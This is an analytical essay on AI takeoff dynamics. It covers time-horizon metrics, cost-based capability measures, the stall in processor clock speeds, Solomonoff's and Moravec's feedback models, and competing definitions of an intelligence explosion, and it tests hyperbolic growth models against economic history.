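| Time | Tasks per failure, A | A² | log₂ A | Reliability, 1 − 1/A |
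|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 75% |
| 1.75 | 8 | 64 | 3 | 87.5% |
| 1.98 | 100 | 10,000 | 6.6 | 99% |
| 2 | infinite | infinite | infinite | 100% |

The hyperbola in the second column and the straight line in the last describe the same system. Its reliability rises by 50 percentage points per unit of time until no errors remain. The number of tasks per failure becomes infinite at t = 2, which is possible because the system has stopped making errors.

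Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning an infinity that comes from the choice of how to measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it. The singularity at the black hole's centre remains in any coordinates.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent might have the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work, which would make METR's 50% time horizon the agent's half-life. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalent for tasks made of separate steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability q and never recovers from a mistake, its 50% horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(q) steps. That is about 7 steps at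 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The first tenfold gain in the horizon takes nine percentage points of accuracy, and the next takes less than one. Progress measured by accuracy on single steps would therefore appear to slow while the horizon kept multiplying.

Measuring how long models stay correct can reveal real differences that accuracy on a single step does not. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns.

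Time horizons are only loosely linked to time between failures, because a constant failure rate doesn't fit METR's data well. With a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR's original paper found it was a quarter to a sixth as long. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's later view that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao also shows that the success curves behind time horizons cannot establish that the rate falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

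The horizon could go to infinity in either case. If the failure rate fell fast enough, an agent's success rate might level off at 60% on even the longest tasks. Its 50% time horizon would then be infinite, even though it would still fail at 40% of those tasks.

An infinite horizon would also cover only the kinds of task in the benchmark. Ord notes that a system with an infinite horizon might still be poor at creative work or at learning from few examples, and that another system might do the same tasks with much less computation. METR (2026) reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks. Ord also doubts that a lengthening horizon would make each round of AI improvement much quicker, because the horizon measures how long the tasks are, not how fast the system works.

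Forecasts that use time horizons have the same problem. METR acknowledges in its note that there is a good argument that AI with fully general abilities would have an infinite time horizon, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But the data provide little evidence about how sharply it would do so. In the AI Futures forecasting model, changing the parameter for this can move the arrival of the first fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

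A different definition of the horizon can also produce a singularity from the same test results. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested, whereas METR uses a fixed success rate of 50%. On the post's definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months instead of every seven, and a hyperbola fitted the trend better than an exponential, although that result depended heavily on the choice of models.

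This happens because the formula divides by the difference between how steeply human and AI success rates fall as tasks get longer. As that difference shrinks to zero, the horizon goes to infinity. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was close to zero, which gave it a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure would drop to 36 minutes. The author warns against over-interpreting the larger number and calls for better human data.

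### Efficiency and the cost of a fixed set of tasks

Algorithmic efficiency has a real unit. Doubling it means getting the same result with half the computation, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. An exponent on this scale therefore has a definite meaning, which is one reason economic models of AI research often use efficiency. Ord says these models describe an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, and do not model an actual intelligence explosion.

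If research depended only on the total quantity of labour, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so his model separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all.

Efficiency and intelligence may not be similar measures in Ord's sense either. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer. On tasks without such a check, performance might level off no matter how much computing power a system had, so efficiency could go to infinity while some abilities stayed below human level. Ord still treats the efficiency models as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

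Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a measure that uses resources but starts from tasks. He takes a fixed panel of tasks, a fixed tolerance for error and fixed prices for resources, and asks how far the minimum cost of each task has fallen. Capability x is the weighted average of

ln(starting cost / current cost)

over the panel. Suppose there are two tasks with equal weight. One has fallen from $100 to $25 and the other from $10 to $5. Then x is (ln 4 + ln 2)/2, or about 1.04, which corresponds to a typical fall in cost of 2.8 times. If costs fall by a steady percentage each year, x rises in a straight line, and if the percentage increases, the line bends upwards.

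The measure x has several advantages over a benchmark score. A company can't raise x by spending more on each task, and cheaper chips don't raise it either, because prices are held fixed. The fixed tolerance for error also keeps x from becoming infinite just because mistakes disappear, as time between failures can.

The main limitation of x is that it can't directly measure new abilities. If no AI system could do a task at any price when the measurement began, the task's starting cost was infinite, and the first success would make x infinite too. An analyst has to leave such tasks out or use the cost of paying people to do them. Burtsev calls x a "local coordinate" for research capability, not a universal measure of intelligence.

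The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR replaced its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the models were the same. METR (2026) later reviewed its methods and judged that the choice of tasks created more uncertainty than the choice of statistical analysis.

Even with the tasks and prices fixed, progress can be expressed as a measure or its logarithm, and Burtsev's reproduction number depends on which is used. The number is the ratio of how much a small gain in x raises research productivity to how much the gain lowers it by making further progress harder. Suppose a 1% fall in costs raises productivity by 1% through better AI assistance but lowers it by 1.5% because the remaining improvements are harder to find. The reproduction number is then 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so small gains fade.

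The same process can also be measured by efficiency itself, e^x, ignoring any delay in the feedback. Efficiency follows a power law with an exponent of ½, so its yearly gains get larger while its growth rate falls. On this scale, Burtsev's formula gives 1/(1.5 − 1), or 2, and small gains appear to amplify. A reproduction number of 1 means exponential growth in efficiency on the logarithmic scale, but only linear growth on the efficiency scale. Burtsev's logarithmic scale is the right choice for asking whether the growth rate of efficiency will rise, because a reproduction number calculated on another scale measures something else.

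## Exponential computing trends and the stalled clock speed of processors

Computing power has generally accepted units, and by most of them it has grown exponentially for decades. Many people have taken this as a sign that change in general will accelerate. Robin Hanson compared the growth rates in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). Over the previous few centuries, consumption per head had doubled about every 35 years and scientific progress about every 15, while computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century. Hanson noted that many people had speculated that the economy would soon grow as fast as computing, or much faster.

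The same figures give a reason for doubt. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about 33-million-fold in fifty years. Over the same period, at their own rates, science grows tenfold and consumption per person less than threefold.

A steady doubling of computing power doesn't by itself raise the growth rate of anything else. A capability that scales as a power of computing also grows exponentially, at a constant rate. If it scales with the square root, and computing doubles every two years, the capability doubles every four years. For its growth rate to rise, either the capability must depend on computing more steeply than any power, or something must raise the growth rate of computing itself, and the usual candidate is computers that improve computers.

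### What doubles

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the period to about two years. This is Moore's law in the strict sense, but people also use the name for several other trends.

| Quantity | What it counts | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor count | Transistors on one chip | Smaller transistors, larger chips |
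| Clock rate | Ticks per second of the signal that paces a chip's circuits | Faster switching, if the chip can get rid of the heat |
| Operations per second | Calculations that one chip does | A higher clock rate, more circuits working in parallel |
| Price-performance | Operations per second for each dollar | Better chips, cheaper manufacturing |
| Installed computing | Operations per second of all chips in use | Better chips, more spending |

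Different measures of computing have grown at different rates, so a forecast depends on which one it uses. In Hanson's account, computing power doubled every two years. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years. Over forty years, the first rate gives about a millionfold gain and the second about a thousandfold.

### Why clock rates stopped rising

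Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740,000 ticks per second, or 740 kilohertz. By November 2004, Intel was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,100 times as fast. Clock speed had doubled every 2.7 years on average, and if that trend had continued, processors would now run at over 1,000 gigahertz. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2024 could briefly reach 6.2 gigahertz, so the top clock speed rose by about 2.5% a year after the Pentium 4.

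In the late 1990s, some forecasters thought that processor speeds were growing faster than exponentially, because the doubling time seemed to have shrunk from two years to eighteen months, and perhaps to twelve. Within a decade, growth had almost stopped.

Clock speeds stalled because of heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had worked out that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and lower its voltage to match, the transistor takes up half the area, switches 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors and run 1.4 times as fast without giving off more heat. For about thirty years this "Dennard scaling" let chipmakers raise clock rates with little downside.

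Around 2005, chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage enough to stop heat per square millimetre from rising as transistors shrank. Transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage rises exponentially as their switching voltage falls. If the voltage stays the same, a transistor that is 1.4 times smaller in length and width and 1.4 times faster uses as much power as the old one in half the space, so each square millimetre gives off twice the heat. If the clock rate also stays the same, the heat still rises by about 40%. Intel cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004 and turned to chips with several processor cores.

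Transistor counts kept growing, doubling about every two years from 125 million in the Pentium 4 of 2004 to 80 billion in the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The H100 is also seven times as large, so the count per square millimetre doubled more slowly, about every 2.8 years.

The H100's clock runs at 1.755 gigahertz, less than half the Pentium 4's clock speed. It still does roughly 990 trillion operations per second, because it does more than half a million in each clock cycle.

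### Serial speed and parallel capacity

Doing many things at once doesn't help when each step needs the result of the one before. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a LessWrong post, examines this limit in language models. A clock cycle on the A100, the H100's predecessor, lasts less than a billionth of a second, but even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 millionths of a second, mostly because of delays in moving data and starting the calculation. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 millionths of a second.

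A typical large language model at the time had around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications, and each multiplication had to wait for the one before it. At 100 millionths of a second each, 200 multiplications take 20 thousandths of a second. The model could therefore produce about 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second in any one conversation, and each token took about 28 million clock ticks. The chip could work on many other conversations at the same time.

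Engineers can trade parallel capacity for serial speed, but only inefficiently. A commenter on the post argued that hardware with a separate multiplier for every connection in a model could run far faster than a brain. They estimated that a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. The post's author called this speculative, partly because signals take time to cross so much silicon. The commenter also conceded that slower systems that share their hardware get more economic value from the same chips. It is much easier for a company with ten times as many chips to run ten times as many AI researchers than to make one of them think ten times as fast.

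### Whether faster computers were already speeding up chip design

The other trends in Moore's law continued after clock rates stopped rising, which is a problem for one theory of why Moore's law was exponential. The theory starts from the fact that chipmakers have to simulate each new chip on existing computers. If simulation takes up most of the design time, faster chips shorten the next design, and the speed of computers sets the pace of progress however clever the designers are.

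If the simulations used in chip design must run one step at a time, chip design should have slowed down when clock speeds stopped rising, but it didn't. If the simulations can run in parallel, any chipmaker could have bought more computers and got ahead of Moore's law. It would be a strange coincidence if better parallel software had exactly offset the stall in clock speed.

Defenders of the theory reply that it was no coincidence. Chip firms plan years ahead on an industry-wide schedule and spend just enough on simulation to keep to it. They had little reason to write parallel software while clock rates were rising, but a strong reason once they stalled. Faster simulation also has limited value, since an engineer who spends 30% of the day waiting for simulations would work only 1.4 times as fast if they were instant.

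This is a plausible account of what chipmakers did, but it abandons most of the theory. It implies that schedules and budgets set the pace, and that computer speed was one factor among several. Taking people out of the process could make computer speed the main limit. If each year's step in Moore's law needed one month of computer time and eleven of human work, AI designers that worked almost instantly would cut the first step from twelve months to one. From then on, simulation would take up nearly all of the time.

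### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

A better-known version of the feedback has AI doing the research itself. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells Solomonoff's model, computers double in speed every two years while people do the research, and then AI researchers take over. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total is

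2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and by then the researchers are infinitely fast. Most of this happens very late. After ten doublings only a day and a half is left, and the eleventh is due in 17 hours, although a modern chip spends months in the factory. Ord makes the same objection, and adds that Moore's law must also have some physical limit.

Solomonoff's own model is different in a way that matters here. His AI researchers don't think faster as computers improve. They get cheaper, so there are more of them. He let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people and starting at 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. Then

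dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation says that spending adds researchers at a rate that depends on how much computing a dollar buys. The second makes the growth rate of computing per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that x doubles every four years if c stays at 1. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dx/dc = Ac/R, so x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R. Putting this back into the first equation gives

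dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so the feedback exponent is 2 and growth is hyperbolic. In Solomonoff's main example, machines equal to the whole human community cost $100 million, and somebody spends $10 million a year on more. The number of researchers then becomes infinite after about 11 years. Solomonoff considered infinity too high but thought a hundredfold increase within those years very likely.

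Moravec found that the feedback leads to a singularity even without an exponential Moore's law to start with. Suppose each generation of computers takes the same amount of thinking to design, two years' worth at the starting speed. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the design times are 2, ½, 2/9 and so on, which add up to 3.3 years. Each generation improves on the last by a smaller percentage, but the design times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into those 3.3 years.

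If the nth generation is only n times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 1, ⅔, ½ years and so on, and these times have no finite sum. A hundred generations take about ten years and a thousand take about fifteen. Speed then grows exponentially, doubling about every 1.4 years. The dividing line between a finite and an infinite sum lies only slightly above n, at n log n, n log n log log n and so on, as in the blow-up condition.

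Ever-faster growth therefore depends on how much the machines speed up their own improvement and how quickly further improvements get harder. A regular doubling of computing power is neither necessary nor sufficient for such growth.

### How much research each doubling took

Hal Finney, a cryptographer, raised the problem of diminishing returns in a 1999 mailing-list thread, *Re: Hans Moravec*. He thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, and he expected losses from coordinating so many computers and people. In Moravec's first model, where each unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed, the singularity would only be delayed from t = 1 to t = 2 if knowledge grew with the square root of speed.

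Another contributor replied that such exercises were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Economists have since measured what Moravec had to assume. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the research effort behind Moore's law by dividing the industry's research spending by skilled workers' wages. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

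The steady exponential growth in transistor counts therefore depended on research effort that was also growing exponentially. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled between 21 and 22 times from 1971 to 2014, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, and each doubling had still been harder than the last by the same percentage, transistor counts would have grown about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of about three millionfold.

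These numbers lengthen the four-year series only modestly. If each doubling takes 14% more research than the one before, but the researchers work twice as fast, it takes 57% as long instead of half as long. The series then adds up to about 4.7 years, so extra difficulty on the scale that Bloom and his co-authors found would delay the singularity by about eight months.

However, the calculation relies heavily on the assumptions that AI does all of the research, that researchers who think twice as fast produce twice as much, and that difficulty keeps rising by 14% per doubling as chips approach physical limits. Most importantly, it leaves out factories and equipment, which have required more and more capital and which faster thinking alone doesn't build.

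### What the clock plateau means for these models

The plateau in clock speeds is a serious problem for the version of an intelligence explosion in which AI researchers think faster as computers improve. That version depends on serial speed, which higher clock rates used to provide automatically. Engineers can still increase serial speed in other ways, such as by using smaller models or specialised hardware, but they have to give up some quality or capacity.

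Stalled clock speeds are much less of a problem for Solomonoff's equations, because parallel chips can run a larger number of researchers as well as serial ones can. But the equations assume that research grows in proportion to the number of researchers, and many researchers can't finish a long chain of dependent steps any faster than one can. Solomonoff's concern was that this assumption might understate the output of machines. In an afterthought, he suggested that multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, since all its parts could share what they knew in full detail, while human scientists have to talk to each other.

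Neither version includes a prediction for research done by people. Human engineers designed every chip between 1971 and 2004, and their thinking did not speed up with the clock, which became 5,100 times faster. The plateau therefore can't show whether AI researchers would have shortened each doubling or found a way to overcome the heat problem.

The stall in clock speed counts against extrapolation. A trend that had lasted 33 years nearly stopped within two or three because of a physical limit, while research effort was still rising. Solomonoff had identified this as the weak point of his model. He wrote that computing had kept getting cheaper only through radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that confidence in undiscovered technologies was a "faith based on performance of the past".

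### Whether growth in computing is speeding up

The supply of computing for AI is growing much faster than Moore's law, but its growth rate has fallen since 2023. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter. This total grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they aren't statistically significant and may come from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

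Each quarter's sales add to the stock of installed chips, so growth in the stock follows growth in sales with a delay. Epoch AI estimated that the stock tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. If we ignore retired chips, these figures imply that the stock grew about 3.9-fold in 2024. If installations then grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports a 2.6-fold increase in the year to mid-2026, close to this projection.

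| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6× | 4.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | about 2.5× | 9 months |
| Installed AI computing | 2025 | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Installed AI computing | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6× | 8.7 months |
| Computation used to train notable models | Before 2010 | about 1.5× | 21 months |
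| Computation used to train notable models | Since 2010 | about 4.3× | 5.7 months |

The figures for training come from Epoch AI's database of models. Human Progress gives the doubling time before 2010, and Our World in Data gives the growth since then. They describe one large rise in the growth rate, when deep learning took off, and fit a single rate to the sixteen years since. That looks like a move from one exponential to a faster one. The most recent data are weak, however, because about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

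Some parts of the industry are growing faster than the whole. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. By Epoch AI's measure, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Both trends can continue for a while without any change in the total, as a few companies and sites take a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

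Li's comparison shows that the growth rate of the same chips' capacity depends on the work being measured. Their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips are much better suited to running agents. The capacity to run agents is probably the more relevant measure for AI that does research, but one year of data is not enough to tell whether its growth rate is rising.

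Much of the growth in computing comes from spending more money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while hardware cost and power needs both doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore grew only about 26% a year. At that rate it doubles every three years, which is slower than Hanson's figure and a little faster than Solomonoff's.

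The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had cost $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts. If cost and power kept doubling every year, the leading system five years later would have $224 billion in hardware and draw 9.6 gigawatts. If companies stopped increasing their spending on each system while performance per dollar kept improving at the same rate, the leading system's performance would grow 26% a year instead of about 150%.

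## Whether an intelligence explosion has already begun

Chip designers have relied on computers to design better computers for decades, so a loop like the one Good imagined already exists in some form. By 2012, long before language models could write useful code, the programmer and essayist Tim Tyler had argued in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that the explosion itself was under way.

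Tyler argues that the feedback behind an intelligence explosion needs only an intelligent system that can change how it works, and that people and their machines together are such a system. He thinks Good was wrong to tie the explosion to a machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual task, which nobody had at the time. His examples of the feedback include chip design and programming. When Tyler started programming, he wrote everything in machine code and had 32 kilobytes of memory, most of which the screen used up. Since then, programs have taken over the translation of code into machine instructions, much of the tidying and testing, and the search for errors. He accepts that individual people aren't getting cleverer, but argues that networks of people and machines do the designing and that those networks keep improving.

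He expects machines to take over the rest of the work in the same way, one field at a time. Even the last step would be gradual, because people would review the machines' code less often as they came to trust it. Tyler doubts that progress would jump when the reviews stopped, since machines would be writing most of the code by then and progress would already be fast.

Part of this has come true. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark), the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This takeover is gradual by Tyler's standards, but it took only fifteen months.

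His claim that nothing sudden would happen at the end is less secure. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew. Suppose a project used to take people 100 days, and AI now does 90 days' worth of the work in one day, while people still do the rest, including review. The project then takes 11 days, about nine times as fast as before. If AI took over the remaining work at the same pace, the project would take just over one day, a further tenfold gain. This gain would be gradual if people gave up reviewing a little at a time, as Tyler expects, but a company racing its rivals might stop reviewing in a month.

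Tyler also traces the explosion back to the first brains. He cites an estimate by Moravec that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, 550 million years ago. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, puts the doubling time at 34 million years. Over the whole period, the first figure implies growth by a factor of about 100 billion and the second by a factor of about 70,000, so both estimates should be treated with caution.

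The brain record is also weak evidence of feedback, because natural selection could have enlarged brains at a steady rate even if intelligence had contributed nothing. Tyler believes intelligence did contribute, first when animals used it to choose mates and later through learned skills, tools and communication networks. That may be right, but the quantity that grows changes from brain volume to tools to processors, and exponential growth in each of them isn't exponential growth in a single quantity.

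### Exponential growth without an explosion

In a talk with the same title as the essay, Tyler explains that by "explosion" he means exponential growth from a chain reaction, as in a nuclear bomb. Ed Felten's Princeton CITP post on computer chess has a good counterexample to this definition. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but its owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". The balance takes 70 years to double, even though interest earns interest, which is the same kind of feedback. By Moravec's estimate, the largest brains grew about 200,000 times more slowly than the account.

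Felten then asks whether a much higher growth rate would make the difference. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for decades, increasing roughly ten billion times, and he judges that its effect on human life was large but gradual. People don't value computing for its own sake, and each doubling brings only a modest improvement in something they do value, such as health. The argument is weaker for the ability to do AI research, because a gain there can directly help produce the next one.

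Tyler defended his usage in the comments on Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*, which was about a paper that used the term for a future event. He wrote that a nuclear explosion begins when the material reaches critical mass, and that nobody would date it from the moment the bomb casing shatters, even though that is when people start to get hurt.

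The comparison supports Tyler's opponents at least as much as it supports him. Critical mass is the threshold at which the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself. Below it, a stray neutron in a lump of uranium can still split an atom and release more neutrons, but each chain of fissions dies out. The comparison therefore supports dating the explosion from the point where the feedback can sustain itself. Tyler's examples show that machines help to design machines, which would be true both before and after that point.

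One commenter replied that nothing counts as an intelligence explosion while humans are in the loop. Tyler answered that there are many loops, that automation has already removed people from some of them, and that occasional human reviews would at most make the explosion "slightly muffled". Another commenter thought the idea involved a system with a single stable set of goals, unlike today's many competing and trading agents. Tyler said this concerned social structure and had little to do with how fast intelligence grows.

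Someone then remarked that most people use the term for something more specific than exponential growth. Tyler largely agreed, writing that explosions "also have to wind up going rapidly to qualify as such".

This concession matters because, if a process must eventually become fast to count as an explosion, nobody can say that one has begun without predicting how it will continue. Tyler makes that prediction in a companion talk, *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, where he argues against a sudden jump but thinks extremely rapid progress is likely. He also points out that the start is hard to date. If Google were the first to build an AI that took off, the takeoff might have started with the company's founding, which was then fifteen years in the past.

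### Begun, and going to intensify

People disagree about whether an intelligence explosion has begun and about whether growth will intensify. If "begun" refers only to what has already happened, all four combinations of answers, or views close to them, have supporters.

Tyler answers yes to both because he expects what he calls the existing accelerating trend to continue. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark comes close to this view in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His company reports "early signs" of AI speeding up its own development, and he expects that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

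Andrey Korotayev, who studies very long-run history, accepts that change has accelerated but doubts that it will keep accelerating. He finds that simple equations describe the growth of complexity on Earth over billions of years surprisingly well. The equations contain a singularity, which he thinks more likely marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slowly fall. Anyone who, like Tyler, counts that long acceleration as the explosion could conclude that it began long ago and is now past its steepest part.

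The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage that Tyler quotes and disagrees with, places the explosion in the future. He says that human-level AI may take a long time to arrive, but that the step from there to superintelligence might take days. On that view, little that happens before human-level AI is part of the explosion, and what happens after it is extremely intense. Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind such forecasts lack support, so he sees no good reason to expect an explosion.

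### What different definitions imply about 2026

Much of the disagreement over whether an intelligence explosion has begun comes from differing definitions. A METR note by Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill lists some uses of "recursive self-improvement". Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, while Favaro and Clark use it only for AI that improves itself with full autonomy. Because of this confusion, Cunningham and Whitfill decided to stop using the term in any technical sense.

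*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) instead defines several concepts that people tend to confuse. The table compares its definitions with Favaro and Clark's definition.

| Definition | What it requires | Has it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | AI helps in some way to make better AI | Yes, and long ago |
| Automatability | AI can match human researchers' improvements on its own, at equal cost | Probably not across the whole of research |
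| Full automation (Favaro and Clark) | AI designs and develops its own successor | No |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | The growth rate rises while outside inputs stay fixed | Probably not yet |
| Intelligence explosion (Cunningham and colleagues) | Capability reaches infinity in finite time | No measurement could show it |

The first definition is so broad that it applies to 1980 as well as to 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies arguably involve feedback, and that AI has had it for a long time.

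Research could be automatable without being fully automated, because people may choose not to automate it. A company might keep its researchers because a regulator insisted, or because it was slow to change, even if AI could replace them. Automatability also requires equal cost, so an AI that matched a researcher at ten times the salary would not qualify. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Favaro and Clark write of full automation, "We are not there yet". Clark puts the chance of it happening by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

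Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rising growth rate. In a laboratory with no people, each doubling of capability might make the AI researchers twice as productive but make the next doubling three times as hard. Each doubling would then take 1.5 times as long as the one before, so progress would slow. In another laboratory, the growth rate might climb even though people still approve every experiment.

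Self-sustaining acceleration is the hardest of these to judge from headlines, because the definition holds outside inputs fixed, while in practice they are growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and computing power also grew quickly. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is therefore not enough to determine whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. By the economists' rough calculation, the feedback has about three-fifths of the strength it needs and is getting stronger.

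The last definition is the strictest and the least useful for dating the start of an intelligence explosion, because growth that is heading for infinity is still finite at every moment before it gets there. When a writer says the intelligence explosion hasn't started, readers need to know whether the writer is using this definition or means that AI can't yet run a laboratory.

### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

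Tyler wanted a broad definition because, he wrote, if the process has gone on for thousands of years, people might already know something about how it works. Economic history is the obvious place to look. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes three phases, separated by the start of farming about 10,000 years ago and the Industrial Revolution about 200 years ago. It leaves open whether they reflect one continuous acceleration or the arrival of new modes of growth.

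The best-known argument for continuous acceleration comes from the economist Michael Kremer. As Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, reasons, an invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. For most of history, better technology also led to more people and hardly to richer ones, so population grew along with technology. Putting the two together, the growth rate of population P is proportional to P itself:

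dP/dt = kP²

This is the hyperbola from the power-law equation, with a feedback exponent of 2. Kremer tested it on estimates of world population going back a million years. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth. The table compares growth in his data with the growth that slope implies, leaving out the intercept, which was close to zero.

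| Date | World population | Annual growth in the data | Growth implied by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00007% |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1700 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The fit is very good between 1700 and 1900. In 5000 BC the fitted slope is wrong by a factor of more than ten, but this hardly affects the overall fit because the fitted and actual slopes are both tiny. If the pattern had continued from 1960, population would have become infinite around 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

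Kremer also had evidence that doesn't depend on these estimates. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. By 1500 their levels of technology followed the order of their land areas, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This supports the idea that larger populations invent more, but the comparison covers only five regions and is little help in estimating the exact exponent.

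Later work on total output gives a lower exponent. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts it between 1.5 and 1.75. David Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model that includes random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. He later gave a figure that corresponds to an exponent of about 1.55. His model puts the singularity around 2047, give or take 16 years.

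Hanson's three exponential modes, described earlier, fit much the same history with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for his best hyperbola. Some of that better fit is expected, because the model with three modes has eight adjustable numbers and the hyperbola has only two or three.

Both readings can fit the same data because a new growth mode starts small. Suppose an old sector of the economy has a size of 100 and grows by 0.1% a year, while a new sector has a size of 1 and grows by 5% a year.

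| Year | Old sector | New sector | Growth rate of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.15% |
| 50 | 105 | 11 | 0.58% |
| 100 | 111 | 132 | 2.8% |
| 150 | 116 | 1,508 | 4.6% |
| 200 | 122 | 17,293 | 5.0% |

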